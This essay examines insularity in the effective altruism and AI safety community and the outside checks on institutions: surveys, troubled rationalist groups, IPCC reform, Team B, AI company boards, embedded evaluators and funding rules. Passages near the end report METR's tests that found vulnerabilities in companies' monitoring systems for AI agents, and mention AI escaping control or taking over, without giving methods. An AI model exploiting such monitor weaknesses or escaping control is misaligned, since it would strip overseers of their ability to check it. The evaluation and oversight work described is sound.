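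People who prioritized long-term causes, including AI risk, were less concerned than those who favoured global poverty. Open Philanthropy was the most trusted of the three organizations in the survey, particularly among the most involved respondents. Those respondents probably knew its work best, but they were probably also the most likely to depend on its grants, and the survey did not separate these two explanations.

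Rethink Priorities repeated some questions a year later, and 398 people answered between December 2023 and January 2024. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reports that average satisfaction with the community had fallen from 6.99 to 6.77 out of 10. Trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism had also fallen slightly, and 46% wanted the community to change more than it had, while 26% did not.

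Both surveys have serious problems with who responded. Only 1,012 of the 3,567 people who completed the main 2022 survey agreed to answer the questions about FTX, and the other 300 respondents came through a separate link. Angry people may have been more willing to answer, or they may have left the community and never seen the survey. The follow-up would have missed even more of those who left, so the loss of trust was probably larger than the small declines the surveys measured.

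### Whether the field does the right work

People in close communities can misjudge what other members think. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey of about 250 people who worked at least five hours a week on an effective altruist cause. About 30% agreed that the movement's shift towards long-term causes was good and 35% disagreed, but respondents had predicted that the community would be much more favourable. This resembles the Missoula sect, whose members kept their doubts about its predictions private.

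A researcher from Rethink Priorities disputed that reading in the comments. In Rethink Priorities' larger surveys, the most involved people ranked AI risk and biosecurity above every other cause. The 250 respondents' predictions were closer to those surveys than to their own answers, so they may have judged the community correctly and been an unusual group themselves.

In February 2026, the organizers of a private conference on existential risk asked attendees about AI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

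| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, range 5–95% |
| Year by which AI is as likely as not to be able to automate over 90% of jobs | Median 2033, range 2027–2045 |
| More effort on preventing people from seizing power with AI | 43 of 59 in favour |
| Technical safety research among the three fields most in need of more resources | Chosen by 15%, tenth of 14 options |

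The leaders therefore disagreed greatly about the danger and somewhat less about the date. Their timelines also affected what work they wanted funded. Those who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing AI itself from taking over, and those who expected it later leaned towards less.

One commenter called the exercise an echo chamber. He argued that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had then given them essays promoting work on human power grabs, a priority that the survey found to be popular. An organizer replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another commenter listed five groups that he thought one label could not cover, including MIRI, academic machine learning researchers and the people around Anthropic.

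AI safety leaders' dates seem to vary less than those of AI researchers in general. Half of the leaders' median dates fell between 2031 and 2036. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, according to a commenter who compared the two, although the questions differed. Some of the leaders' agreement comes from selection, since a person who expects AI in 2100 is unlikely to make a career of AI safety. The leaders may still be right, because AI researchers in general have mostly expected progress later than it came.

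Insiders as well as outsiders complain that the AI safety community is insular. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked whether the community had made any big mistakes, they most often said that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. People who are asked about mistakes will usually name some, so these answers do not measure how serious the problem is.

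### Leverage, MIRI and CFAR

Surveys miss most of the people who leave, and former members often know best how a group treated dissent. Their accounts may be inaccurate, though, because they rely on memory. In the follow-up survey, respondents recalled their satisfaction shortly after the FTX collapse as 6.9 out of 10, but the same people had reported 7.4 at the time. They may have been thinking of a worse month that came later, or later events may have changed their memory of that period.

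The best-known accounts appeared in October 2021. Zoe Curzi wrote about her time at Leverage Research, a Bay Area group that studied psychology and had very ambitious plans to improve the world. She described intense psychological sessions with people who also had power over her work, and said that leaving had been traumatic. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, then compared Curzi's account with her own experience in a LessWrong post. She described secrecy, fear of an AI catastrophe and several mental health crises among people around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning.

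Other people who knew these circles disputed Taylor's explanation in the comments. Scott Alexander, for example, put more of the blame on a group of friends outside both organizations. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because a crisis can have several causes and nobody compared the people around MIRI with similar people in other demanding jobs. The accounts are much better evidence of what their writers went through than of how common such experiences were.

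For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed ten people associated with Leverage and other groups on the edges of the rationalist community. Brennan is an insider, and the interviewees included Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. Because of these ties, people who would have refused most journalists agreed to talk, but the ties may also have made Brennan kinder to the wider community.

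The interviews help explain why accounts of Leverage differ so much. Leverage consisted of many small research groups, and some stayed fairly normal to the end. In others, members put one another through long, distressing sessions meant to uncover their hidden beliefs. Some members came to believe that demons could pass from mind to mind, and factions fought each other with occult rituals. The groups kept their research secret from one another, so a member of a more normal group could honestly report seeing nothing wrong.

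### What the troubled groups had in common

Brennan also looked at rationalist groups that turned out reasonably well, which makes the causes easier to assess. Except for CFAR, the groups in the table were not part of the AI safety profession, although many of their members cared about AI safety.

| Group | What members did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Black Lotus | Ran a camp at the Burning Man festival under a dominant leader | Abuse, though some members also gained skills and confidence |
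| Leverage Research | Psychological research and other projects | Some groups functioned well, others became abusive |
| The Zizians | Followed an unusual theory of decision-making and cut off old friends | Links to six violent deaths |
| Benton House | Shared a house, learned to program and looked for jobs | Largely successful |
| CFAR | Taught and tested reasoning techniques | Some blurring of work and therapy, but nothing close to Leverage |

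Isolation is one of the causes Brennan's interviewees emphasized most. Leverage's researchers lived together and usually dated one another, and the organization handled their meals, transport and mail. Like the most demanding communes, it left people with few outside ties. Other rationalists unintentionally made this worse, because Leverage members had to defend their employer whenever they went to a party and so went to fewer of them.

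Believing that the world is at stake can make every quarrel seem enormous and almost any sacrifice reasonable, but the belief alone is not enough to ruin a group. Residents of Benton House held it too, and their group was not ruined. The belief may even help someone whose next task is ordinary and useful. One resident, Mike Blume, arrived depressed and unemployed, and got himself out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety.

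A single leader's authority mattered in Black Lotus. When a follower objected to something he had done, the leader would ask several others what they thought, then send whoever agreed with him to talk to the objector. Leverage's former members, however, told Brennan that no one person was to blame. People in its troubled groups were both victims and perpetrators, so removing one leader would not have solved the problem.

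The most convincing explanation for why some groups did better than others is how their members spent their days. Groups that spent their time on long, tense conversations about one another's minds tended to go wrong, while those with a task in the outside world tended to do better. Even within Leverage, a team developing a cryptocurrency functioned better than the psychology teams. CFAR tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that did not seem to help. Troubled people may have been drawn to psychological work, which could explain some of the difference between teams.

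Taylor offered a further explanation when Brennan interviewed her. Rationalists distrust conventional experts, she said, but many still "outsource their thinking to others." Distrusting experts has sometimes helped them. Brennan notes that rationalists were right about masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic and were among the first to warn about AI.

Nobody knows whether groups with very strange beliefs are unusually common among rationalists. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen such groups, some of them harmless. That is one in ten if the community has produced 60 small, intense groups, but one in a hundred if it has produced 600. We would also need the same figures for churches, start-ups and other Bay Area communities.

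### Open argument and new arrivals

Taylor's criticism of MIRI appeared on the website that Yudkowsky founded, and the harshest objections to the 2026 leaders' survey appeared directly below it. A closed community would not normally publish such criticism of itself. The leaders' estimates of catastrophe also differed too widely to suggest a single doctrine.

The problem remains even when the argument is public, because most of the people arguing are already insiders. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. A sceptical economist can read every post but may never learn which objections members raise with one another in private.

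The field has also attracted many more people since 2023. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says the field has responded to criticism of its ideological sameness by including more work on governance and on how whole systems fail. But MATS now rejects nearly as large a share of applicants as Harvard does, so its selectors could choose either a much more varied group than before or one that agrees with them even more closely. The backgrounds and timelines of the people it accepts would show which has happened.

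In 2026 some people argued that the movement needed more than new researchers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that a March protest in San Francisco drew at most a couple of hundred people, although most Americans were uneasy about AI. The essay proposes an alliance with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that Congress would act on AI anyway, and that the law would reflect whichever organized groups showed up.

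Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objected that a movement that took up every issue would drop extinction, the concern it was meant to address. He thinks the field's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could damage both. His worry has some support from a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, in which extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, reports that the safety community is split over the idea of a broad movement. Sun sees a real risk of wasted effort but thinks broad politics and precise policymaking can coexist.

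A broad alliance takes years to build, so the case for it is stronger if the decisive AI systems arrive in 2040 than in 2027. But a larger movement would not necessarily make better forecasts. People who join because of a data centre near a school add votes and perhaps recruit neighbours, but they are unlikely to check how the AI Futures Project estimates a doubling time. To check its forecasts, the field needs machine learning researchers, economists and forecasters who disagree with it, and it could recruit them without building a mass movement.

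## Institutions that accepted outside checks

An organization can recruit people who disagree with it and then ignore them, or dismiss them when they become inconvenient. An outside critic's independence depends largely on who appoints and pays the critic, who decides what to publish, and who can end the arrangement. Even an independent critic can be wrong, so it helps to start with older cases whose results we know.

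### The climate panel and the glaciers

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the earth kept warming at the current rate. An Indian glaciologist had speculated about that date to *New Scientist* in 1999, the conservation group WWF repeated it, and the IPCC cited WWF. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate scepticism, acknowledges that relying on WWF fell short of the IPCC's standards of evidence. Graham Cogley and three other glaciologists later calculated that the ice would have had to melt about 25 times as fast as it did between 1960 and 1999 for the forecast to come true.

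The IPCC already had outside reviewers, but Deccan Herald (2010) reported that IPCC authors had neglected both the reviewers' comments and the existing research. In a November 2009 paper, the Indian government questioned whether the glaciers were shrinking so fast, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, called the paper "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the mistake about two months later.

In March 2010 the IPCC and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an umbrella body for the world's science academies, to conduct a review, according to the United Nations. The council examined the IPCC's procedures but not its scientific conclusions, according to PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010). It found that IPCC authors had often assigned confidence levels to statements "so vague they cannot be falsified", according to Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures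 Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*. The council wanted authors to take reviewers' objections seriously, report genuine controversies and use unpublished sources more carefully. It also asked for a conflict-of-interest policy.

Science News' *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes* adds that the council proposed term limits for the eight most senior officials and a committee to make urgent decisions between annual meetings. Pachauri was already in his second six-year term. According to Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate*, the council thought 12 years was too long in such a fast-moving field. Pachauri welcomed the recommendations but declined to resign.

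By the end of 2011 the IPCC had adopted most of the changes, along with a procedure for correcting errors. It limited future chairs to one term, with possible exceptions, though Pachauri, the sitting chair, stayed until 2015.

The IPCC helped to choose its own critic, which is a weakness. But the academies had their own reputations to protect, they published their criticism in full, and the IPCC's member governments decided which changes to make. No later IPCC report has caused a comparable scandal. This is only modest evidence that the reforms worked, because authors who know that journalists are looking for mistakes would be more careful even without the reforms.

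The reforms mainly guarded against exaggeration. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists more often err towards caution. They cited the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise, which left out faster ice flow that researchers could not yet model. An AI safety group that relied only on peer-reviewed work would make fewer mistakes like the glacier date, but it would probably also expect AI advances later than they happen, since much of the best recent evidence never appears in journals.

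### The devil's advocate

In 1587 the Catholic Church created the office of Promoter of the Faith, better known as the devil's advocate, whose holder argued against candidates for sainthood. The Church appointed and paid him, heard his arguments in private and could abolish the office at any time. In 1983 Pope John Paul II greatly reduced the office's role. Other officials now prepare a historical case about each candidate, and the Promoter chairs a meeting of theologians.

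The rise in canonizations that followed is weaker evidence of the office's value than people often suggest. John Paul II canonized 482 people between 1978 and 2005, while the earlier popes of the twentieth century had canonized 98. But 340 of the 482 belonged to three groups of martyrs, from Korea, Vietnam and China, and earlier popes had already beatified (the step before sainthood) nearly all of them under the old procedure. John Paul II also wanted saints from more countries and required fewer miracles.

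The remaining 142 canonizations still average more than five a year, up from little more than one, so the weaker office may have contributed to the increase. We can't tell whether it let through more mistakes, because nobody can independently check whether a canonization was wrong. The office is therefore poor evidence for appointing a critic. In Nemeth's experiments, appointed critics also did less good than real dissenters.

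### Team B

In 1976, the CIA let people who actually disagreed with it check its estimates. Some of the president's intelligence advisers thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union. The CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let three panels of outsiders see its secret data and write rival estimates. The best-known panel, chaired by the historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet aims, and its members already took a pessimistic view of them.

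Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the exercise after the government declassified the panel's report, found serious errors. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and suggested that this might mean the system was already in use. Jensen's sect in Missoula had similarly treated missing evidence as support for its beliefs.

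In 1989 an internal CIA review concluded that the agency had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its forces in every major estimate since the mid-1970s. Team B had therefore pushed an estimate that was already too high even higher.

The Senate's intelligence committee criticized the panel in 1978 for representing only one segment of expert opinion. Secrecy made the problem worse because the panel's conclusions leaked to the press within weeks, but the public could not examine the evidence until the 1990s.

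Team B's sponsors had reason to worry about complacency because the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile building in the 1960s. AI forecasters have also mostly underestimated progress in recent years. They may overcorrect if they invite only critics who expect advanced AI even sooner. It would be safer to invite outsiders who disagree with the organization in both directions, and to put predictions in writing so that the critics can be scored too.

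### Boards and trusts at AI companies

OpenAI once gave its nonprofit board the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote on it. On November 17, 2023, the board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

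No outsider could overrule the directors, yet they lost because the organization they controlled was worth little without its staff and Microsoft's computing power, as resource dependence theory predicts. Employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and many of them stood to lose a great deal of money. The directors weakened their position further by staying silent about their reasons. If an organization wants its board to be able to stop it, its staff would need to understand in advance what the board might stop and why.

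OpenAI's later restructuring is a better example of an outside check. In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Under the final agreement that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint the company's directors. A safety committee kept the power to stop a release.

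The attorneys general probably succeeded largely because OpenAI did not appoint or pay them and could not dismiss them. But nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, which makes the result less reassuring.

Anthropic chose a different design, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. They also choose their own successors, but Anthropic chose the first five trustees, several of whom came from effective altruism or from charities the movement supports. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trust has not yet faced a public conflict like the one at OpenAI, so nobody knows whether the directors it appoints would hold out against the company's staff and investors.

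The trust also did not prevent Anthropic from weakening an important promise. The company's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. By June, according to Tom's Hardware, its position was that it would slow down or pause only if rival companies verifiably did the same, since a halt by one company would only change who leads. This reasoning may be correct, but the change shows the limits of a promise that the company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep.

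Companies sometimes slow down without a binding rule. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) noted in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety. In a written exchange in the British Parliament, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the MP referred to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next model, but the minister's answer did not confirm it.

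On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped commitments. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and the center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The center had received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor invested in Anthropic, so such financial ties do not always prevent criticism.

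Anthropic answers that kind of charge mainly with its argument about unilateral pauses, but it has also called for outside limits. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from the company's head of UK and Ireland to a parliamentary committee, cites Dario Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic at least could not drop a legal limit on its own.

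### Evaluators inside the companies

The Center for AI Safety can publish whatever it likes about Anthropic, but it has to rely mostly on public information. METR has much better information but less freedom to publish. The table compares four sources of outside criticism of Anthropic.

| Critic | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic invites it | METR's donors, though Anthropic provides free access | METR, apart from redactions | Anthropic or METR |
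| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard yet | Either company |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The British government | Largely the institute | Anthropic can decline to submit a model |
| Signers of the November statement | Nobody | The organizers | The signers | Only the signers |

METR's position has become stronger over time. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier Alignment Forum post, explained that METR had only piloted informal evaluations with AI companies and had no formal arrangements for access. METR later began reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, but Anthropic kept the right to veto a review or redact any part of it. Those terms still applied in October to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers reported that Anthropic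 had redacted nothing and that their conclusions had not changed, but they had based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report.

Outside reviewers found problems even with a veto in place. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and expected it to revise its report. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week tests of the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own AI agents. A METR employee found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in a test published in March, and employees of METR and Redwood Research found a number of vulnerabilities at OpenAI in a test published in October. These vulnerabilities are among the few concrete results of outside checks in AI safety, because a company can repair them and someone can test the repair.

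In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication, a point Boero (2026) emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

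Three weeks later METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, so it was evidently not just trying to please the company. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for how much AI speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

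Outsiders still have to take much of METR's work on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the report. White refused on December 4 to provide an unredacted version, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied that day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. His request seems reasonable, since Anthropic's stated worry is that the evidence could help rival developers, and a committee can read a document without publishing it, though each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely.

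Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, a month before Anthropic announced the arrangement. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's November reports are evidence against the suspicion that friendship would keep it from reporting uncomfortable findings, but they do not address Gyges's other main objection, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it chooses.

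Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Unlike banks, which cannot remove their supervisors, AI companies can decline outside checks. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. Even permanent access is not enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open warnings about it but had been slow to force it to act on them.

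Cotra, who works at METR, worries more basically that it may be premature to talk about auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to prove false. The InterAcademy Council made a similar complaint about the IPCC. Publishing the evidence, rather than asking a few trusted evaluators for a verdict, would let more people test the methods.

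OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with four embedded assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting AI) and Goodfire (a company that studies what goes on inside AI models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A short delay may be harmless for a security flaw that OpenAI needs to repair, but it matters more for a warning about timelines, because a finding that AI is speeding up research could lose much of its value in a few months.

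With four assessors, one can notice what another misses. But METR now works inside both companies. If its methods err in either direction, the same mistake could affect both companies' safety decisions and most published timelines.

### When the company pays its evaluator

METR says its donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has long declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it acknowledges that they let it use their models for free. Losing free use of the models would make its work harder, but METR could still pay its staff.

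Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it admits that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. The firm is so large that its future is unlikely to depend on Anthropic's payments, but the future of its evaluation team may.

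The best evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from Gujarat, in western India, where factories traditionally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a randomized experiment with several hundred plants, published in 2013. In the treatment group, auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool and inspected plants chosen at random. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

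Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell how much the common pool achieved without the repeated measurements. Smoke is also much easier to remeasure than the risk that an AI will escape control. Still, the new system had measured results, and AI companies could copy most of it by paying into a fund that someone else manages.

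Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's small pooled fund for alignment research, according to Manifund. Researchers who depend on such a fund have less reason to please any one company, as long as the companies do not choose the projects.

### Rules for funders and grantees

Funders have adopted rules of their own, most of them too recent to judge by results. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default donate any stake they acquire in an AI or biosecurity company to the Against Malaria Foundation. They want to make AI policy grants without having a financial interest in the companies that the policy affects. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

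This rule is sensible because Coefficient gains nothing if the companies' share prices rise, and the malaria charity does not make AI policy. But the rule applies "by default", which allows exceptions, and Coefficient can change it. It also covers only the two organizations' own investments, so a grantee's findings could still make a donor who holds AI shares privately richer or poorer. The rule will be tested when a grantee publishes something that lowers the value of a company in which Coefficient has invested.

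Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its pooled fund. A grantee can therefore criticize an AI company without worrying that its own funding comes from that company's staff. But Astralis must also turn away people who may soon be the field's largest new donors, including company employees who worry about safety as much as it does. If more funders adopted the rule, independent groups might have much less money just when AI companies were growing fastest.

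Pooling donations does not guarantee independence. If twelve donors give equal amounts, a fund loses about 8% of its income when one leaves. But if one of the twelve gives 80%, the fund is nearly as vulnerable as that donor's direct grantees. A group that wants to reduce its dependence should therefore ask a pooled fund what share of its money comes from its largest donor and who can dismiss its managers.

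Regranting lets more people choose which projects to fund, but the money still comes from the same donors. In 2022, FTX's Future Fund gave budgets to more than 100 regrantors, who could find projects that the fund's small staff would have missed. They all lost their budgets when FTX collapsed. Nobody has published a thorough comparison of their choices with the staff's, so the field's largest experiment with regranting showed the risk of relying on one donor more clearly than the benefits of regranting.

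The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a similar method for urgent grants. Manifund reports that around 40 people can each approve grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and that their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Support from one of them also makes an applicant eligible for the fund's next main round. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had received one of these grants, so in practice the 40 people do much of the screening. An applicant with an unfashionable timeline needs to convince only one of them, but this helps very little if they all have similar views.

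The same fund's advisory panel is a much weaker check, because the company behind the fund chose the members and can ignore their advice. The panel might still improve decisions, since its members know the field. Outsiders could judge whether it does if the company published how often it rejected the panel's advice and what happened to those projects, without revealing which member said what.

Jaan Tallinn is trying to get AI companies to inspect one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5–20 million for starting such inspections, in which companies would look for security problems in a rival's model before its release, under independent supervision. Rivals have the expertise and a reason to look hard, but they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, or to quietly agree not to look too closely.
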